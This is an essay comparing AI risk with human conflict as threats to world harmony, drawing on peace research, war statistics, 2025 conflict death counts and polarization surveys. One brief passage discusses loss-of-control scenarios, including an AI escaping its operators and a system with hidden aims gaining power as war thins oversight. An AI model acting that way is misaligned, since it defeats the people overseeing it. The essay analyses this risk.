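# Is AI a greater threat to world harmony than human conflict and social division?

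## What is being compared when AI is set against human conflict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes text, makes pictures, carries out tasks on computers and helps armed forces identify targets. Some people fear that it will turn citizens and states against one another, or escape human control. Others reply that people were killing and hating one another long before computers existed, and that people are still the danger. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because the facts are incomplete, and partly because "threat" and "harmony" each have more than one meaning and much of the harm at issue would come from people and AI together.

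The term "AI" is also loose. Giovanardi (2024), in *AI for peace*, argues that measuring the effect of AI on peace requires asking "what AI" as well as "what peace". AI here means generative models (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text, images or code), the agents that developers build on them to carry out tasks, and military systems that use machine learning, which is software that learns from data. Feed-ranking algorithms, which choose the posts a social media user sees, also use machine learning, but they are older and simpler, and are not called AI here. ICIP's *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, an essay from a Catalan peace institute, links AI to growing contempt between political camps, but its main examples are the feeds of TikTok, Facebook, X and YouTube, and findings about those feeds may not apply to chatbots.

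### Peace, and why harmony is not agreement

Peace researchers mostly start from a distinction that the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung drew in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). Galtung kept the ordinary idea that peace is the absence of violence, but broadened "violence" to mean anything that keeps people's actual lives below what they could be, given the knowledge and resources of the time. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but a death from it today is, because it happens despite all the medicine now available.

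Galtung called violence personal, or direct, when a person commits it, and structural when it lies in the way a society distributes power and resources and no identifiable person commits it. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. Negative peace is the absence of personal violence, and positive peace, which Galtung also called social justice, is the absence of structural violence.

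Positive peace matters because a country can be quiet and still be close to bloodshed. Galtung compared the violence in a "law and order" society to the work stored in a compressed mattress spring, which shows only when the mattress comes apart. But a researcher who cares only about justice may end up excusing violence used to achieve it. Galtung declined to rank violence and injustice because he thought both were enormous and tended to occur together.

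Under so wide a definition, almost any avoidable misfortune counts as violence, which makes it hard to compare AI with war. Later work uses narrower definitions. Giovanardi cites the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank that ranks countries by peacefulness and defines positive peace as the attitudes, institutions and structures that create and sustain peaceful societies. Comparing AI with conflict requires similarly narrow definitions. Negative peace is the absence of organized violence, meaning war, other armed conflict and armed groups' attacks on civilians. Positive peace is a state in which relations and institutions are fair enough, and people trust them enough, to keep violence from returning.

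Even within negative peace, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. One index that Giovanardi discusses scores countries on how deadly their conflicts are, how much danger civilians face, how far the fighting spreads and how many armed groups take part. Unmanned weapons could kill fewer people but spread the fighting over a larger area, which would be an improvement on the first criterion and a decline on the third.

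Harmony requires more than negative peace, but it doesn't require everyone to agree. *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (Li, 2008) explains that the Chinese minister Yan Zi, who died around 500 BCE, compared harmony to a soup. The cook needs water, vinegar, salt and plum as well as the fish, and balances them by making up for what is lacking and reducing what is too strong. Confucius applied the same idea to character, saying that the morally refined person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", while the petty person does the reverse. On Li's reading, Confucian harmony depends on tension between different elements, and people have to keep working at it.

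The classical texts order these differences, however, by assigning each family member a part: the father is caring, the son filial and the wife deferential. Li regards this as the bias of a patriarchal society and wants marriage rebuilt as an equal partnership. A household that counts as harmonious in the classical texts can count as structural violence under Galtung's definition, as in his example of the million husbands. Wong (2020), in *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement*, asks whether the ideal of harmony can work where people hold different views of the good life, and answers that harmony and freedom can support each other, though conflict between them is always possible.

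Harmony can usefully be defined as people and groups living together without violence and trusting one another enough to settle their differences. This definition allows for fierce arguments in a parliament whose members accept the vote, but not for a country kept silent by secret police. It also does not assume that the world was peaceful before AI. Galtung called the world of 1969 "basically non-harmonious".

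### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether AI or human conflict is the greater threat may want to know which does more harm now. Counting mostly answers that question. Wars kill people every day and do much more harm than can be attributed to AI alone.

Or the person may be asking which could do more harm in the future. Counting past harms won't settle this, because the worst outcomes on either side have never happened. We have only arguments about how each could cause harm and forecasters' numerical estimates of each danger.

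The question can also be about change, that is, which of the two adds more to the conflict and division the world would have had anyway. The two sides are then different kinds of thing, because human conflict makes up most of what the world would have had anyway. One can ask what AI adds to it, but asking what human conflict adds requires imagining a world without human conflict, which has no historical example.

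People deciding how to use their money, votes or working years also need to know where acting would do the most good, which depends on more than the size of a problem. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* explains this for epidemiology, the study of the causes of disease across populations. The share of a disease that comes from one cause doesn't show how preventable that cause is, and ranking causes by share can easily mislead. *Great power conflict*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looks at three things: how likely a war between major powers is, how bad it would be, and whether there are promising ways to lower the risk. It also considers competition over advanced AI as something that may increase the danger, so work on one problem can also be work on the other.

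Many disagreements about AI and war are between people who have answered different questions. The same person could believe, without contradiction, that war does far more harm today, that AI might do more in thirty years, and that the next million dollars would be best spent on a hotline between two nuclear powers.

### The baseline, and what AI adds to it

Judging how AI changes conflict or division requires a baseline, which is the level expected without AI. The added risk is the difference AI makes to that level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a similar distinction for harm involving large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its "baseline risk" is the risk without these models, which analysts estimate largely from how often such events have happened before, and its "marginal risk" is what the models add.

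The risk AI adds can be negative, meaning that AI reduces conflict below the baseline. ICIP's essay, though gloomy overall, suggests that AI could reduce disputes between herders and farmers by forecasting droughts and helping to plan the use of land they compete for.

The baseline for judging AI's effect is a guess about what would have happened without it. The past is a convenient but unreliable substitute, because conflict also changes for reasons other than AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could feed larger catastrophes as AI improves. One of its cases is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute this rise to AI, but according to the paper, what has spread from conflict zones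 so far is human skill, not knowledge of AI.

Earlier AI models are also a poor baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging a new model only by comparison with the models already available. Each new model can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. Measuring the total risk requires a comparison with a world without AI.

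Societies were never harmonious, but it does not follow, as is often argued, that AI cannot be adding much conflict. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, has arithmetic that shows why. If 100,000 people breathe in something that triples a rare disease that would otherwise strike one of them a year, there are two extra cases. If they breathe in something that raises lung cancer by only 10%, and 70 of them would have got it anyway, there are seven. The weaker effect causes more cases because it acts on a larger base.

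Whether AI works like this depends on whether it acts as an amplifier, that is, something that makes an existing conflict likelier or worse without being its original cause. The idea is not new. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that effects of AI which researchers had already documented could magnify the likelihood of other catastrophes, with no need for a machine of human-level intelligence. Kempkey and colleagues give the idea a form one can calculate with. In one of their models, the chance that a smaller war grows into a war between great powers is a product of four terms:

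*how often smaller wars occur × how often great powers join on opposing sides × how often that escalates × how often attempts to calm it fail*

If AI made escalation 50% more likely and changed nothing else, the expected harm from escalation would also rise by 50%. That increase would be tiny in a nearly peaceful world but could mean a great many deaths in a violent one. So if AI amplifies conflict, a long record of human violence is a reason to worry more about AI. If AI calms conflict, the same arithmetic makes it more valuable in a violent world. The record does show that AI did not start human conflict, which is relevant to blame but is a poor guide to how much risk AI adds.

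The opposite argument, that AI is a greater threat than war because it is dangerous, does not compare the two. War is dangerous too, and calling something dangerous does not establish how likely or how large the harm is. When Kempkey and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that AI will increase some part of the risk, they mean only the direction of the change, and they tell readers not to infer that the effect is large. They also make every such judgement conditional on smaller states and armed groups obtaining capable systems, and they do not try to predict when that might happen.

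The two categories also overlap. Many of the worst AI dangers are wars. For example, a crisis may escalate into war because automated systems leave leaders minutes instead of hours to decide. If one person counts that war under "AI" and another counts it under "human conflict", it adds to both totals, and neither can be used in a comparison.

AI seems to fall outside the overlap only when it becomes a party to a conflict, meaning an actor that pursues its own aims rather than a tool that others use. An army that fires a weapon using machine learning is still the party to the conflict, whereas a system that escaped its operators and worked against them for its own ends would be a party itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that such loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. Without the AI there is nothing to lose control of, so the AI adds all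 of the risk.

Even this is connected to human conflict. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could push governments and armed groups to deploy AI systems before anyone has made them safe, and that states worn down by long fighting might use AI to replace missing officials and analysts. A system with hidden aims would then have more power and fewer people watching it. They call this the most speculative part of their study and do not put numbers on it. If they are right, AI and war each make the other more dangerous.

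### A worked example with invented numbers

A toy case with invented figures helps show what happens to the comparison when AI and human conflict strengthen each other. The case has four versions of the coming decade, which differ only in whether AI and human conflict are present.

| Version of the decade | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor human conflict | 0% |
| AI in a peaceful world | 2% |
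| Human conflict without AI | 10% |
| Both | 20% |

The last row is 20%, but it would be about 12% if the two dangers did not affect each other. The extra 8 percentage points are the interaction, which exists only because AI and conflict are present together.

In the world with both AI and human conflict, removing AI lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, a drop of 10 points. Removing human conflict instead lowers it from 20% to 2%, a drop of 18 points. Adding these drops to find what each is responsible for gives 28 points, out of a risk of 20. The total is too high because removing either one also removes the 8 points that come from their interaction, so the sum counts those points twice.

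This is common in epidemiology. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease that researchers assign to its several causes can add up to more than 100%. In the toy case, AI accounts for 50% of the risk and conflict for 90%. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that damages the intellect, is an extreme example. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, as *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, describes. Removing either eliminates the disease, so it would be odd to ask whether the genes or the diet did more.

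Asbestos and smoking are closer to the toy case, since each can cause lung cancer alone. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* cites a 1979 study of American insulation workers in which smoking raised the risk about tenfold, asbestos about fivefold, and the two together about fiftyfold. If a smoker exposed to asbestos has a risk of 53, then 1 is the baseline risk everyone has, 10 comes from smoking, 4 from asbestos, and 38 from the combination. According to the review, there is no biological way to divide those 38 between the two.

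Researchers can disagree about the size of an interaction. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which pools 17 studies, found that the combined risk was more than additive but not multiplicative. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, those exposed only to asbestos had 2.72 times the risk of people exposed to neither, those who only smoked had 6.42 times, and those exposed to both had 8.90 times, where simple addition would give 8.14. That is a far smaller interaction than 38 out of 53. The estimates differ this much even though lung cancer has decades of medical records, and nobody has comparable records for AI and war.

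*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes a method that can be used to split the interaction fairly. It divides a disease among its causes by removing them one after another, recording what each removal saves, and averaging over every possible order. With two causes there are only two orders. Removing AI saves 10 points if it is done first and 2 if second, an average of 6. Removing conflict saves 18 points if it is done first and 10 if second, an average of 14. The two averages add up to the full 20 points, and the result is the same as giving each side half of the interaction.

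Under that convention, conflict accounts for more of the danger than AI, by 14 points to 6, but the two orders give different results when taken separately. Removing conflict first attributes 18 points to conflict and 2 to AI, while removing AI first attributes 10 to each. If the invented figure for conflict without AI is lowered from 10% to 9%, removing AI first attributes 11 points to AI and 9 to conflict, and the other order's result doesn't change. One person can then say that AI accounts for more than half of the danger, and another that human conflict accounts for nine-tenths of it, without either making a mistake.

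The average is also the wrong number for many decisions. In the original example, a government that can regulate AI but cannot abolish war stands to save 10 points, so the average of 6 is of no use to it.

Removing one cause can also alter another. In Ferguson and colleagues' work on stroke, for example, a change of diet also changes blood pressure. Ending human conflict would surely alter AI as well, because states would have no wars in which to test it as a weapon and less reason to race one another to build it. The AI in the peaceful row of the table might therefore be a different technology from the one people are building now. Kempkey and colleagues leave such interactions out of their models, and they warn that this can make the total too low where the dangers reinforce one another, or too high where a single driver, such as the spread of AI capabilities, appears under several headings.

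If AI and human conflict multiply each other, the question of which is the greater threat has no single answer. It depends on which one we imagine removing and whether the other is still present.

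## How violent has the world been without AI?

The baseline for violence has to come from wars and killings in which AI had no part, which include nearly all of those in human history. But researchers have argued for decades about how violent people were in the distant past, whether they have become less violent, and whether the surviving data are good enough to show a change.

### Before there were states

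In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley accused fellow scholars of making the past look more peaceful than it was. He compiled death rates that anthropologists had recorded in tribal societies and estimated that a typical society lost about 0.5% of its people to war each year. At that rate, war would have killed some two billion people worldwide in the twentieth century.

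The anthropologist Douglas Fry thinks such figures come largely from the wrong societies. Farming villagers have crops to raid and defend, but for most of its existence our species lived in small bands that moved around and owned little. In 2013 Fry and Patrik Söderberg published a survey of 148 killings in 21 such mobile societies. A lone killer was responsible for more than half of them, and most came from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Fry calls most of these killings homicide and reserves "war" for one group attacking another.

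Some of the dispute is therefore about words. If a band of thirty people fights no wars, but one man in it kills another every twenty-five years, its rate of killing is about 130 per 100,000 people a year, more than twenty times the world's homicide rate today. So Fry could be right that war came late, and Keeley could also be right that life before states was dangerous. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, a study of a killing site in Spain, treats the idea of a non-violent past as disproved, but how much hunter-gatherers killed, and why, remains open.

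Another approach is to estimate how much killing to expect from humans, given how much related species kill their own kind. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the same species, whether by fighting, infanticide or cannibalism. The average was 0.3%. Closely related species tended to have similar shares, so the researchers could estimate a figure for humans from our position in the family tree. They got 2%, close to what they found for prehistoric bands and tribes. The human figure then changed as political organisation changed. War and homicide together now cause roughly 1% of deaths worldwide.

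The 2% is an inference about ancestry, and it doesn't mean that people are bound to kill at that rate. Chimpanzees and bonobos are very close relatives but differ greatly in how often they kill. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates, but that nobody can tell whether both inherited the habit or each acquired it separately. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 primate species, including humans, and treated killing and milder aggression as separate traits. Ancestry had a stronger effect on killing than on milder aggression. They concluded that the two had evolved separately, so a species can apparently show a lot of mild aggression without killing especially often.

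### Pinker's case that violence has declined

The clearest long fall in violence is in European homicide. The criminologist Manuel Eisner pooled historians' estimates from coroners' rolls and court records, and found rates of very roughly 20 to 40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages, compared with about 1 in the middle of the twentieth century. The medieval rates depend on guesses about town populations, and better medicine now saves some victims who would once have died. But most of the fall came before modern medicine, and it is too large for bad population figures to explain.

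In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker used this fall to help argue that a person's chance of suffering violence had declined over the long run. Pinker combined tribal death rates like Keeley's, Eisner's homicide figures, the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, and the absence of war between great powers since the early 1950s. Pinker gave much of the credit to states that keep a monopoly on force, and also to trade, literacy and a widening circle of sympathy, but wrote that the decline could reverse.

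The claim about homicide has held up well. Most of the debate since has been about war, especially in the decades after 1945, often called the "long peace".

### How a long peace can be luck

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, proposed in the mid-twentieth century that wars follow two simple rules. One is about timing. Each year carries the same chance of a new war, however long it has been since the last one. The other is about size, and it has the form

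*Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)*

where *x* is the number of people a war kills, *Pr(x)* is how often wars of that size occur, and α is a constant that sets how quickly large wars become rare. Statisticians call this a power law. It gives what they call a heavy tail, meaning that enormous events are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both rules on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The data fitted both rules. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the best estimate of α was 1.53 ± 0.07.

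It's easy to misread that exponent. Putting a war ten times as large into the formula multiplies the frequency by 10^(−1.53), or about 0.03, which suggests that such a war is only 3% as likely. But the formula describes wars of one exact size, and what matters is usually the chance that a war reaches a given size *or more*. To get it, one adds up the whole curve from that size upward, which lowers the exponent by one:

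*Pr(at least x) ∝ x^(−0.53)*

Each tenfold increase in battle deaths multiplies the chance that a war is at least that deadly by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.30. So of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people in battle, roughly 30% kill at least 100,000, about 9% at least a million, and 2% to 3% at least ten million.

If human heights were distributed like the sizes of wars, with the same average height as now, Clauset calculates that 180 million Americans would stand 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass one tiny person after another and might conclude that giants had died out. Someone living through a run of small wars could likewise conclude, wrongly, that large wars had ended.

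To see whether the years since the Second World War are such a run, Clauset generated many simulated histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical record, so the simulations had no built-in trend toward peace. In reality, a large war, which Clauset defined as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the later period.

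The peace would have to continue for about another 100 years to count as a trend by the usual statistical standard. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years, and thought a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might give a shorter estimate. Even if no large war had broken out anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

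The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any one century, but this estimate depends almost entirely on that single war. Wars began every 1.91 years on average, so a century has about 52 of them. If each has a 1 in 95 chance of matching the worst war on record, the chance that at least one does is about 43%.

### Two thousand years of wars

Clauset's data cover under two centuries and leave out civil wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that, taken literally, it implies an infinite average death toll per war, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are.

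They got round the problem by transforming the data. If *Y* is a war's death toll, scaled up to today's population, *L* the smallest toll counted and *H* the population of the world, they replaced *Y* with

*φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))*

For any ordinary war, this leaves the toll almost unchanged. But as *Y* approaches *H*, *φ(Y)* grows without limit, so they could apply the standard mathematics for tails with no upper end and then convert the answer back. They estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. Averaging past wars is therefore likely to underestimate the danger by at least a third, because the record is too short to include a representative number of the very worst wars.

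They also found no trend in how often very destructive wars began over the last 500 years. Cirillo writes in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". In a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he and Cirillo repeat the finding that the risk has not been falling.

Cirillo and Taleb admit that the old data are poor. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but historians long relied on a fall in the tax census, which may have happened because there were fewer officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. They reran the analysis with death tolls drawn at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and with conflicts removed, and the shape of the tail hardly changed. This is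 reassuring about the tail but less so about trends, because resampling can't add wars that nobody recorded.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how far those conflicts escalate. Relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, the use of force did not decline steadily over two centuries. It had been rising before it fell sharply at the end of the Cold War, a fall that fits Pinker's account. Braumoeller also found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow very deadly. If that is right, the world since 1945 has been lucky in how its wars developed, and has no special protection against the next one.

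### Pinker's replies

Pinker answered Taleb's early criticisms in a 2012 essay, and the reply has some force. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* discusses Richardson and power laws at length, and it doesn't promise that peace will last. It also covers much more than large wars. A heavy tail in war deaths is no reason to doubt that European homicide fell or that states abolished slavery. The evidence for the long peace also goes beyond death counts. Great powers have stopped fighting one another directly, and rich countries, which used to conquer their neighbours routinely, have stopped doing so. A model that treats every war as a random draw leaves out these changes.

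Clauset words his conclusion fairly modestly. The simulations can rule out a dramatic change after 1945, but not a smaller one. Failing to detect a trend is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when the test would need another century of data to detect one.

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide deaths by population. Pinker does, to measure how likely a person is to die violently. Clauset objects that this assumes war deaths naturally grow in line with world population, which would mean that doubling the number of Canadians makes a war in Yemen more violent. World population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The psychologist Robert Epstein, whom Cirillo and Taleb quote with approval, asked whether Pinker would be content with two million war deaths a year once there are nine billion people. Dividing by population also gives the most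 weight to the events with the worst records. Per head, the An Lushan rebellion was deadlier than the Second World War if it killed 13 million people, but not if it killed a tenth as many.

In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel reran Clauset's test using battle deaths per 100,000 of world population and found evidence leaning towards a real change after the Second World War. They argue that this is the right unit for asking how likely a random person is to die in a war. That seems correct, but so does Clauset's objection that a person's risk can fall simply because the population has grown, even if the processes that produce wars haven't changed.

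The quiet of the last eighty years is therefore not a safe guide to the chance of a catastrophic war without AI. The fall in homicide, however, has been too long and too large for chance to explain.

### The dead of 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes the most widely used annual count of organized violence. It recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists all eight, including Russia's war in Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and Thailand and Cambodia.

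About 244,600 people died. Roughly 153,000 of them were killed in state-based conflicts, including civil wars, in which at least one side is a government. Another 76,500 died in one-sided violence, where a government or an organized group deliberately attacks civilians. About 14,500 died in non-state conflicts, such as those between drug cartels. The war in Ukraine killed 94,700 people, or 62% of those who died in state-based conflicts.

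News reports often wrongly call the whole total "battle deaths". Even the summary of the annual report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses Uppsala's data, contains this mistake. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, gives about 245,000 "battle-related deaths" and, a few lines later, 153,000 battle deaths. The difference is about 92,000 people, 76,500 of whom died in massacres and other attacks on civilians. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) followed Rustad's first usage and so counted those 76,500 as battle deaths.

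The two institutes also rank 2025 differently because they compare it with different periods. Uppsala calls it the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, while PRIO calls it the third deadliest since 1989. Both are right, since only PRIO's period includes 1994, and 2022 was worse than 2025 in both periods. In *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, Davies, Engström and colleagues put deaths in 2022 at 310,000, largely from the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Bartlett overlooks 2022 in stating that 2025 had the most deaths since 1994. DW names 2021 as the year besides 1994 that was deadlier than 2025, but the current Uppsala series, which Poleg charts in *Deaths in Organized Violence*, shows the peak in 2022, at about 317,000.

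These rankings can change as researchers find more deaths. *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) gave Uppsala's first count for 2022 as at least 237,000, which is lower than the present figure for 2025. The 2022 count later rose, and the 2025 count could too.

The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, so organized violence killed about 3 in every 100,000. The table compares that rate with others. The homicide figure comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which counted about 458,000 killings in 2021. The rate for Rwanda is based on an assumed 800,000 deaths. The rates for the world wars are based on the middle estimates in Cirillo and Taleb's data, 15.4 million deaths for the first and 73 million for the second, averaged over the length of each war.

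| Cause of death | Deaths per 100,000 people in the world, per year |
|---|---|
| Organized violence, 2025 | 3 |
| Homicide, 2021 | 5.8 |
| Genocide in Rwanda, 1994 | 14 |
| First World War | about 200 |
| Second World War | about 530 |

Ordinary murder kills nearly twice as many people as all the world's wars and massacres did in a year that both institutes rank among the worst in decades. The two categories overlap a little because police may also record a cartel killing as a homicide. But war deaths have a heavy tail. The Second World War killed people at well over a hundred times the rate of 2025, so one such war would outweigh more than a century of years like 2025.

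The gap between 2025 and the world wars is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts based on where they occurred* (2026) points out that some historical totals include deaths from famine and disease, while the Uppsala figures leave them out. Some countries also have much higher death rates than the world average. In Sudan, which has about 50 million people, direct violence killed more than 70,000 in 2025, or about 140 per 100,000. That is not far below the world's average rate during the First World War.

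### El Fasher, and how much of the toll involved AI

El Fasher is a city in Darfur, in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. They besieged the city for 18 months, built earth walls around it to starve the people inside, and captured it in October 2025. Uppsala's best estimate is that 60,000 people died in the massacres that followed.

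The number of conflicts rose in many places in 2025, but the rise in deaths came from a single massacre in El Fasher. One-sided violence killed 14,200 people in 2024 and 76,500 in 2025, according to Rustad. Without El Fasher, the 2025 figure would have been about 16,500, and the total for all organized violence would have been about 185,000, slightly lower than the roughly 187,000 in 2024.

The estimate is uncertain. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), an analysis by the conflict researcher Paola Vesco and colleagues, explains why another monitoring organisation, ACLED, counted only about 19,000 deaths in all of Sudan that year. ACLED includes only deaths it can link to a particular incident, and uses the lowest figure when sources disagree. Uppsala also includes deaths reported as totals for a longer period or a wider area. For El Fasher, it used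 an estimate that Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab made from survivors' reports, satellite images and other evidence. Uppsala's high estimate for the city is 75,000. Few people could record separate incidents during the massacre because the city was sealed off, so Uppsala's method seems more likely to come close to the true death toll.

AI has no visible role in the accounts of how people died in El Fasher. allAfrica reports that the UN human rights office interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses and documented over 6,000 killings in the first three days, at least 4,400 inside the city and more than 1,600 on the roads out. Fighters shot people in summary executions, often choosing them by ethnicity. In one case, UN News (2026) reports, they fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 sheltering in a university dormitory and killed about 500. Some commander may have used a chatbot or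 a drone with image recognition during the siege, but armies could have done all of this in 1950, and it is hard to see how removing those tools would have saved the city.

AI's share of the rest of the 2025 toll is less clear, because Uppsala sorts deaths by who attacked whom and not by weapon. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where armed forces are known to use AI in drones and to choose targets, account for about 109,000 deaths, or 45% of the total. The number who died *because* of AI must be far smaller, since both wars began for other reasons and artillery, bombs and piloted drones would have killed a great many people anyway. Drones also caused nearly three quarters of the verified civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to New Vision's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026), but many drones have a human pilot, so these deaths can't all be attributed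 to AI. The level of violence in 2025 therefore seems a reasonable, if slightly high, estimate of what it would currently be without AI.

AI could be having a large effect on war even though the death counts don't show one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) points out that a war can become large in only three ways: it starts large, it lasts a long time, or the fighting grows more intense. Suppose AI affected one of these strongly enough to double the rate of large wars, from the post-1940 average of one every 12.8 years to one every 6.4. Under Richardson's timing rule, the next decade would still have about a one in five chance of no large war. If AI had no effect, the chance of two or more would be nearly the same. Ten years of data could easily be misleading, for the same reason that nearly sixty years of relative peace could not prove Pinker right about war. Researchers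 will have to study how AI changes particular decisions and weapons, because its effect will take generations to show in the totals.

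## How divided were societies before AI chatbots?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and chatbots came into mass use within months. Chatbots can't have caused the division that surveys found before then, so the preceding decades provide a baseline for distrust and hostility, just as the record of war provides one for killing. Feed-ranking algorithms were in use for part of that time, so the baseline includes any effects they had.

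Political scientists distinguish disagreement over policy from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side. Neighbours who disagree about taxes can still look after each other's children, and people can loathe the opposing party even when they want much the same taxes as its voters. Affective polarization is the better sign that a society is becoming less harmonious, because people can disagree about policy and still live in harmony.

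### How the feeling thermometer works

Researchers measure hostility between parties by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm. A Democrat who gives the Democrats 75 and the Republicans 20 has a gap of 55 points, and researchers average these gaps over everyone who identifies with a party. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* reports that the average American gap rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. That increase is 1.08 times the standard deviation of the 1978 gaps, so if those gaps followed a bell curve, an average partisan of 2020 would have been among the most hostile seventh of partisans in 1978.

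A person who rates the two parties 60 and 5 also has a gap of 55, so the gap alone doesn't show whether people like their own party more or the other party less. In the United States, ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points a decade while the gap grew by 5.6. Americans' ratings of their own party must therefore have fallen too, by about 0.6 points a decade, so the whole increase in the gap came from lower ratings of the other party.

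With more than two parties, the calculation gives larger rivals more weight. Suppose a Swede rates her own party 80, a large rival 50, and a small rival 20, and the small rival has a third as many supporters as the large one. The gaps are 30 and 60, the weights are three quarters and one quarter, and her score is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 37.5. Even a widely detested party adds little to a country's polarization on this measure if it is small.

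### Dislike rose in some countries and fell in others

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro built their series from 149 surveys in twelve rich democracies, most of them going back to the 1960s or 1970s. The table gives the average change in the gap per decade.

| Country | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
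| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period (left-hand column), polarization rose in six countries and fell in six. After 2000 (right-hand column), it rose in ten of the twelve. The evidence that democracies have been growing more hostile everywhere is therefore stronger for the years after 2000 than for the whole period.

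The estimates in both columns are fairly uncertain. Most of those after 2000 depend on between three and seven surveys, and only the American rise and the German fall are clearly different from zero. Question wording also affects the results. When American surveys asked about the parties in two ways in the same years, the trends differed by 1.2 points a decade. The American increase is too large for these problems to explain, but Switzerland's place just behind it is less certain because it depends on six surveys.

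These trends are the baseline for judging AI's effect. If the American gap kept growing at its post-2000 rate, it would reach about 65 points in 2030 even without chatbots, so a survey that found a gap of 65 that year would not be evidence that AI had divided people. In Germany, where the gap had been shrinking, even a gap that stayed level would need an explanation.

Polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to be online, even though the internet is an obvious possible explanation for the rise. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017), by the same three economists, found this by combining nine measures of polarization and comparing groups of Americans that differed in how much they used the internet. On eight of the nine measures, polarization rose more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39.

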